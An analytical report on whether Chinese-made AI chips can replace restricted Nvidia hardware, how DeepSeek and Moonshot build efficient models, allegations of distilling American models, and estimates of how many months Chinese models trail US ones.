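Meituan, the delivery company that makes the LongCat models, makes the most ambitious claim. It says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. A cluster of that size would have enough computing power. Even if each chip were half as fast as an H100 and ran half as efficiently, the cluster would match 12,500 H100s and could finish the training run in the earlier worked example in about four weeks.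 Keeping 50,000 chips synchronized for that long would be harder. If the claim is true, it would be much stronger evidence than iFlytek's models that Chinese chips can support large-scale training.

Zhipu's case is less clear. The latest Zhipu model that Unemployment Labs examined has a Hopper fingerprint, which suggests that Zhipu used Nvidia chips for at least part of the work, but it could have done the rest on Ascend.

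### Is Huawei catching up?

The case that Chinese-made chips can't replace the restricted ones rests mainly on how fast Nvidia is improving. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire calculated that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, their combined computing power would fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's. McGuire was arguing against selling H200s to China, but his conclusion doesn't depend on pessimistic assumptions about Huawei. His optimistic assumption for 2025 was 800,000 chips, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about that many.

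In September 2026 Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026). The 960 should be about twice as fast as the 950, with 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB a second, according to iXBT's *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). Epoch AI's forecast of a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027 compares Nvidia's Rubin with the 950. If the 960 arrives on time, Rubin would be about nine times as fast, which is still a wider gap than today's. Epoch AI updated its report a week after Huawei's announcement and kept its estimates of 4 per cent and 1 per cent.

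Demand for Huawei's AI chips is growing quickly. Huawei expects them to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But Chinese customers have few alternatives, so their orders reflect their need for chips more than Ascend's quality. If Nvidia sold the 5.9 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for $40,000 each, its revenue would be about twenty times Huawei's 2026 forecast. Huawei has also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

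Progress in memory could change the forecasts most. CXMT aims to open an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2026 and expand production in 2027. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to present an HBM design with data connections twice as dense as those in the memory Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. So far only a conference programme describes the design. It involves bonding whole wafers together very precisely, which could mean low yields and high costs. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will reach HBM4, the latest generation, by 2028. Even on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

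To make faster processors, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, a technique that stacks layers of circuits to make up for SMIC's larger transistors. Huawei says a partly folded phone chip has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. AI chips are harder to fold because they are larger and much hotter, and Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with much smaller transistors in 2028.

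Huawei could replace much of what China has lost without matching Nvidia's worldwide output. Its estimated production for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the Nvidia and AMD compute that China had imported legally, but less than a third of the 3 million H200s that McGuire feared the United States might allow into China in a single year.

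## How do developers build strong models with fewer or weaker chips?

Developers who are short of chips can design a model that needs less arithmetic for each token, keeps less in memory, uses numbers with fewer bits and leaves chips idle less often. DeepSeek did all of this for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. V3 is now far behind the best models, but DeepSeek described its design in unusual detail, and many later large open-weight models share parts of it.

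DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on that cluster. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), explains that the company's engineers matched each design decision to a hardware constraint.

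### Four savings in DeepSeek-V3

The mixture-of-experts design saves the most because it reduces the amount of arithmetic. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. V3 replaces nearly all of its feed-forward networks with sets of much smaller ones, called experts. A router scores every expert on how well it suits the current token and sends the token to the eight highest-scoring experts, whose outputs are added together, weighted by score. One further expert processes every token.

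Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, works this way. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that training it took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, for similar or worse results. Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters per token, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so V3's mixture of experts alone could account for almost all of the difference in chip-hours.

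Experts are stored on different chips, so if the router sends too much work to a few experts, their chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers used to discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight their outputs get. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and slightly raises it for underused ones.

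All the experts still have to fit in memory. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights take up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. DeepSeek processed prompts on groups of at least 32 chips.

Compressed attention reduces the other large demand on memory, the key-value cache. In ordinary attention, every layer stores a set of keys and values for each token in the conversation. V3 instead stores one much shorter list of numbers and multiplies it by learned weights to recover the keys and values when needed. This adds some arithmetic, but a chip generating text usually has spare computing capacity while it waits for data from memory.

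V3 also learned to predict more than one token ahead. During inference, a small extra module can guess the following token, and the main model can check that guess in the same pass it uses to generate another token. When the guess is right, the chip produces two tokens while reading the model's weights roughly once.

The third saving came from doing most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can force the software to round many small ones to zero. DeepSeek limited this error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. Each group was a set of 128 intermediate results or a 128-by-128 block of weights. DeepSeek also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2 per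 cent in one test. Its software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. The most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, stayed at 16 or 32 bits.

DeepSeek compared this method with 16-bit training on two smaller models. The 8-bit models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit models' loss, which is about as much as loss varies by chance.

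Finally, on DeepSeek's H800s, sending tokens to experts on other chips took about as long as the calculations, so a simple schedule would have left the processors idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, processes two groups of text at once and sends the data for one while it calculates with the other. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 cores for moving data. The method also requires two copies of the weights, but splitting the experts across many chips keeps the extra memory small.

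Each H800 could send data to other chips in its server at about 160 GB a second in practice, but to other servers at only 50 GB a second. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four servers. The token crossed the slower network between servers once for each server, then used the faster links inside to reach its experts.

A rough check suggests that the reported chip-hours are plausible. The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours. Performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time would take about 35 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak. An ordinary well-tuned 16-bit run reaches about 40 per cent, so DeepSeek's engineering roughly made up for the extra traffic that the experts created but did not make each chip exceptionally fast.

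Only one of the four savings, the work on communication, addresses a limitation caused by the export controls. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, and every developer has to pay for arithmetic and memory, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to use a mixture of experts, compressed attention and 8-bit numbers even with unlimited access to H100s.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This became famous as the cost of V3, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data.

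Those experiments can take a lot of compute. The larger of the two models in the 8-bit comparison was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek trained it on roughly a trillion tokens, presumably once in each format. By the same rule as before, testing this one design choice would take about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP across the two runs, or nearly 8 per cent of V3's training compute.

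The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving users. Buying the chips at $25,000 each would have cost about $51 million before servers, networking and buildings, although the company could use them for other work afterwards. DeepSeek reports only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, for the final stage of training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In that stage V3 learned from the answers of one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the cost of training that model is not included.

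The $5.6 million is therefore what it would cost to repeat the final run with the design finished and R1's answers already available. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people have questioned the numbers. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Sparse attention and longer conversations

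Several models can now handle a million tokens at a time, which few could do two years ago. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the arithmetic grows with the length of the conversation, as does the cache. Since V3, Chinese developers have put much of their effort into reducing this growth.

DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, has two versions. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of attention in alternating layers. The first merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. A small component that needs little compute scores all the merged entries and selects the most relevant, and the model applies full attention only to those. In a conversation of a million tokens, V4-Pro would have about 250,000 merged entries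 and select 1,024 of them. The second kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800, few enough for the model to use them all. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Its cache is also about 2 per cent of the size required by a common form of attention, which stores eight sets of keys and values at 16 bits. In a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers, the common form would use about 250 GB per conversation, compared with about 5 GB for V4-Pro. Leaving aside the memory needed for the weights, eight H100s could hold two conversations of a million tokens with the common form and about 128 with V4-Pro's. For a company with few chips and many users, this may matter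 more than any saving in training.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion per token, selecting 16 of its 896 experts, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Most of its layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, which the model updates after each token. A fixed-size summary loses details, so the other layers keep a compressed cache of the whole conversation. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 summary layers and 24 cache layers in K3's published configuration. Cache layers are therefore about a quarter of the total, which the paper finds is also the typical share among seven models from 2026.

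Very sparse models are harder to train. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in V4's loss, which they traced to extreme values in the expert layers that the router seemed to make worse. They found that choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the router's weights prevented the jumps, although they don't fully understand why. This method slowed training by about 20 per cent while in use, so the software switched it on only after a jump. Moonshot had earlier modified Muon, a method for adjusting weights during training, to avoid similar jumps. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the company trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any.

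### Fewer bits, and more than one kind of chip

V4 and K3 both store most of their weights in 4 bits each. Their developers used quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights to 4 bits during the later stages of training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. For now, 4-bit weights take up less memory and bandwidth, but DeepSeek says they don't yet make the arithmetic faster, because today's chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. If all of K3's weights were stored at 4 bits, they would take up 1.4 TB and fill the memory of 18 H100s, compared with 70 at 16 bits.

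Training a model at 4 bits from the start is less established. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) tried it on a model with 16 billion parameters. After 160 billion tokens, the loss was 0.61 per cent worse than with 16-bit training, compared with 0.29 per cent for 8-bit. That is a small penalty, but V4 and K3 are at least a hundred times larger and were trained on far more text. Hopper chips also can't do 4-bit arithmetic directly, so on them the method mainly reduces memory use and data traffic between chips.

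In V4, DeepSeek extended its earlier work on communication by dividing the experts into small groups. While the chip calculates with one group, it receives the data for the next and sends out the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested this on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, and reports that inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with good software that lacked the method.

*DeepSeek-V4* also gives a formula for how fast the links have to be. Let h be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and d the width of an expert. Processing one token in one expert takes 6 × h × d operations, and moving the token there and back takes 3 × h bytes. The chip can hide all the communication behind the calculation if

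C/B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

where C is the chip's speed in FLOP per second and B the speed of its links in bytes per second. V4-Pro's experts have a width of 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 FLOP per byte.

| Chip | 8-bit speed, trillion operations a second | Links, GB a second each way | FLOP per byte (limit 6,144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1,979 | 200 | 9,900 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 450 | 4,400 |
| B300 | about 4,500 | 900 | 5,000 |
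| Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Of these chips, only the H800 fails the test. Its links would be too slow to keep up if it ran V4-Pro at full speed, though chips rarely run that fast. The Ascend 950 passes easily because it calculates slowly and has fast links, which helps explain why Huawei's linked systems suit mixture-of-experts models.

Moonshot also designed for several kinds of hardware. Kimi (2026), the company's announcement of K3, says the company chose the model's 4-bit and 8-bit formats "for broad hardware compatibility". Moonshot also tested how well K3 could rewrite low-level programs for Nvidia's H200 and for a chip from an unnamed second vendor. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the company's work of this kind. If models become good at adapting software to unfamiliar chips, Nvidia's long lead in software will be worth less. Moonshot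 still recommends running K3 on systems of at least 64 linked chips, which most users don't have access to.

New model designs can be hard to run on any chip. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei had documented how to run V4 on Ascend by the day of its release, while Nvidia's own inference software ran it poorly and AMD's had problems for the first few days. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* reports Huawei's claims that all its current Ascend systems support V4 and that it has adapted one of them for training the model. That gives customers a way to train V4 further on Chinese hardware, but it doesn't mean that DeepSeek trained the original on it. The traces in V4's weights point to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

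### Training models to reason

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has the same number of parameters as V3. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, describes reinforcement learning as the defining feature of R1's training. The model learns from its own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked, so nobody has to write out example solutions, and the main expense is the computing power for the attempts.

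The version that DeepSeek uses is called group relative policy optimization. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and each receives a reward r. Training then adjusts the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, and the two correct answers score 1 and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Older methods usually trained a second large model to predict how well an answer would do. Comparing answers within a group makes that second model unnecessary, which saves a lot of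 memory and computation.

The method works best in mathematics and programming, where correctness is easy to check. For open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 also judged its own answers against written criteria. V4 does something similar, and DeepSeek trains the model's ability to judge along with its ability to answer.

Distillation can pass the results on to another model with much less computing power. If a strong model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and writes 20,000 tokens each time, it produces a million tokens, on average, for each good solution. A weaker model can then learn from that solution alone. Without such examples, a small model might never solve the problem, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. DeepSeek used R1's answers this way to train several small models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

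V4 relies on distillation even more. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and the use of tools, then combined them in one model. The combined model, or student, writes its own answers, and at every token DeepSeek compares the probabilities it gave to the possible next tokens with those of the relevant specialist, the teacher. Training reduces the difference, which it measures as

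KL = Σ p(student) × log( p(student) / p(teacher) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The student gets feedback on each token rather than a single mark for the whole answer, and it learns to recover from its own mistakes. But the developer needs the teacher's full probabilities, which closed models generally don't reveal. A company that copies a competitor's model through an ordinary account usually gets only text, so it has to use a cruder form of distillation.

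### Accusations of copying American models

American laboratories often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. They object when competitors use false accounts to distil their models, and most prohibit such distillation in their terms of service. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit extraction ends and standard industry practice begins.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. The requests focused on programming, tool use and reasoning, and some of DeepSeek's had Claude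 grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The White House made a similar accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Users had already noticed K3 calling itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested K3 and found that it did this in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been sharing data about attempts to copy their models.

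In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports nearly 300,000 such requests in one case. Anthropic believes that Moonshot then trained Kimi on the answers, and says that DeepSeek and Xiaomi also distilled its models. If the allegation is true, sending requests to Claude would also have saved Moonshot some of its scarce computing power.

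Before the September report, China's commerce ministry defended the companies, saying that claims of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis, and threatened countermeasures. Researchers outside the government have also been sceptical. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several pointed to a lack of evidence and some to K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic's account is detailed, but the company competes with these developers and outsiders cannot check its logs. K3's habit of calling itself Claude is weaker evidence, since text written by Claude is now common on the internet and could have entered the training data without deliberate copying.

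Even if the accusations are true, distillation explains only part of these models' strength. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens of useful text, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would total 17 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of the text that Kimi K2 learned from. DeepSeek's would total less than a billion. The main training stage, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, still needs trillions of tokens and thousands of chips. Claude's answers also cannot account for sparse attention, efficient communication between chips or low memory use, which depend on a model's design and software.

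But the last stage of training uses little text and has a large effect on behaviour. It took less than 0.2 per cent of V3's chip-hours. Seventeen billion tokens would be a very large collection of examples for that stage, and good examples of an agent completing a long task are expensive to produce. Distillation may therefore explain much of some Chinese models' ability to use tools and write software. Fable could have contributed to K3 only at this stage, because Anthropic published Fable's system card in June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, which left too little time to train a model of that size from scratch.

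Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because copying on this scale also takes advanced chips. The argument is weak for simple copying. Training a model with K2's 32 billion active parameters on 17 billion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in a day. The argument is stronger when Claude supplies tasks or grades, because the Chinese developer's own chips must then generate every attempt at a task.

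### Does efficiency replace compute?

DeepSeek and Moonshot responded to more efficient training methods by building larger models, as developers with plenty of chips do. By the usual rule for estimating compute, training DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens required about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. Moonshot's K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2.

V4-Flash gives some idea of what efficiency alone can do. Training it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3, yet it beat V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests of the untuned models. Some of the improvement came from better data, and DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on more than twice as much text. V4-Flash can also match V4-Pro on many reasoning problems if it writes more intermediate text. In such cases the developer saves compute in training but uses up part of the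 saving with every answer.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast methods improve. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about sixfold each year, but its range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. One of its earlier studies put the rate closer to three. Moonshot claims that its own K3 model gets about 2.5 times as much from its compute as K2, which came out a year earlier. The rate is hard to measure more precisely because developers change the design, the data and the amount of training together, and some methods help large models more than small ones.

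Multiplying a developer's compute C by the efficiency of its methods A gives a simple estimate of its effective compute, C × A. If two developers use the same methods, the one with ten times the compute also has ten times the effective compute. To cancel that advantage, the smaller developer's methods would have to be about 15 months ahead if efficiency improves sixfold each year, or about 25 months ahead if it improves threefold.

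Few developers can keep such a lead, especially if they publish their methods. DeepSeek and Moonshot release weights and detailed reports, and DeepSeek gave away the Nvidia version of its new communication software. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 share most of what has become the standard recipe. The models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which come from a different developer than Kimi K2, follow DeepSeek's expert design. Google has far more chips than DeepSeek, and its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes multi-token prediction and quantization-aware training. The leading American companies publish much less about their best models, so they can adopt Chinese methods while keeping their own secret. They can also run more of the experiments that produce new methods.

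Better methods weaken a control more when it is meant to keep a particular capability out of reach. In the earlier example, a training run took 35 days on 10,000 H100s. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, about 280 H100s could produce an equally good model in the same time after two years. That is well below the 757 H100s that a foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the run would need about 1,100 H100s, and at the bottom of Epoch AI's range it would still need 10,000.

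## How far behind does a shortage of chips leave a model?

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. That is a short lag for a country with perhaps a fifth of America's computing power. It is partly explained by the speed of progress, since when the whole field is moving fast, a developer with far less compute soon reaches the leader's recent level. It is harder to tell how much of the lag the export controls cause, because Chinese developers also earn less, can still use many American chips and may have learned from American models' answers.

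### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It calculates the lag for each day as the time since the best American score on its Capabilities Index was last as low as the best Chinese score, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and has been as short as four months. The series ends in December 2025, before any Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. In Epoch AI's later data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed o3 in April 2026, scoring 151.6 points to o3's 147.3.

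The length of the lag depends on the starting date. K2.6 scores slightly above GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. But the best American score stayed close to GPT-5's until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so by Epoch AI's method K2.6 was only about five months behind. The scores are also uncertain: K2.6's range of 148.4 to 159.3 could put it anywhere from just below GPT-5 to just above GPT-5.5, although part of that error probably affects all models alike.

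Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, or about 8 points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average was three months. This comparison gives similar results to the one between countries because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But only the comparison between countries is relevant to export controls, because if an American company published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would vanish without any change in how far Chinese models trail American ones.

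The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, has found a somewhat longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

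p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale it publishes, every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. It would solve 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an even chance. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that OpenAI sells cheaply, scored 749, not far below the best Chinese model CAISI had tested.

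Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar result for cyber tasks. According to NDTV, Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

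| Source | Comparison | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Best Chinese and best US models | Index of dozens of tests | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | The same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and US models | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | Nine tests in four fields | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
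| UK AISI, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

### How a test can flatter a model

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it about level with models that were eight months old. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. The choice of tests matters a great deal because two models can score about the same on one test and very differently on another.

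| CAISI's scores, per cent | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81 | 75 | 74 |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench) | No | 78 | 42 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 79 | – | 46 |
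| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 71 | 39 | 32 |
| Attacking a browser component (ExploitBench) | Yes | 41 | 21 | – |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate these models. GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Public questions and their answers end up in training data, and developers can also train a model on many similar problems. Either would raise the model's score on the public test without making it equally good at unfamiliar work.

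Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 also scores only about half as much as GPT-5.5 on the two security tests, whose tasks are public. The ranking of American models also changes from test to test. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench. Hard tests made of long tasks seem to separate models better than short questions do, whether or not they are public.

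The way a tester runs a model affects the score too. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a bigger difference than the gap to GPT-5.5. CAISI also switched off the American models' outer filters when it tested their abilities, so ordinary customers may get less from those models than CAISI did.

CAISI has a stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. Outsiders also can't check PortBench. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind in cyber capability, and Epoch AI's index, which doesn't depend on CAISI, gives similar lags.

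Public rankings vary much more. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a calculation by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench test in early October, with 81.1 points to 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the leading Chinese model had 47 points on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and the leading American one had 65, a gap of 28 per cent. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising on the same test.

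A single estimate of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the best American models would hide large differences between tasks. When K3 came out in July, it beat those models at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind them at attacking computers. Across 41 flaws in the software that runs programs in the Chrome browser, the strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. These cyber tests were preliminary and covered a narrow set of tasks.

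The measured lag also depends on when a model is tested, and evaluations published in the week of its launch show the lag at its shortest. K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Suppose a developer releases a model every T months and is g months behind on each release day. Its lag grows by a month each month between releases, so on average it is g + T/2 months behind. If it releases a model every six months and each launches four months behind, its average lag is seven months.

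### Turning a compute gap into months

If the leader's training compute grows fivefold each year and methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold. Suppose another developer uses the same methods but always has a tenth of the compute. It reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown tenfold, which takes d years, where

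15^d = 10, so d = ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85

or about ten months. In general, if the leader has R times as much compute, compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of a, the delay in years is

d = ln R / ln(c × a)

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, a large gap causes a short delay. Doubling the leader's advantage adds only about three months, whether the advantage started at twofold or fiftyfold.

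| Leader's compute advantage | Delay if efficiency grows 3× a year | If it grows 6× | If it doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 7 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| 20 times | 13 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 16 months | 34 months |

A developer short of chips can be ten months behind the leader even when the leader's advantage is large. It could match where the leader was ten months ago without better methods than the leader's, but to match the leader today it would need methods about two years ahead.

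The calculation's main assumption is that both developers use the same methods. Chinese developers publish their methods, but the leading American companies mostly don't. If the smaller developer's methods were six months out of date, its delay would grow by about two and a half months.

It also assumes that the ratio between the two developers' compute stays the same. If the smaller developer's compute grew threefold a year while the leader's grew fivefold, the delay would lengthen by a little over two months every year. For the first year or two, the effect on models would be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

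The delay is short only because the field is moving fast. If growth in the leader's compute slowed from fivefold to twofold a year, a tenfold advantage would mean a lead of 15 months instead of ten. A slowdown at the frontier could therefore make Chinese developers appear more months behind even if nothing about their chips had changed.

Finally, the formula treats capability as a single quantity that depends only on effective compute. Published estimates of training compute suggest how rough this simplification is. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ by the usual rule. If American training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the frontier would have reached about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the time DeepSeek released V4-Pro, about 20 times what V4-Pro used. For that gap, the formula predicts a delay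 of 11 to 13 months, but CAISI measured eight months.

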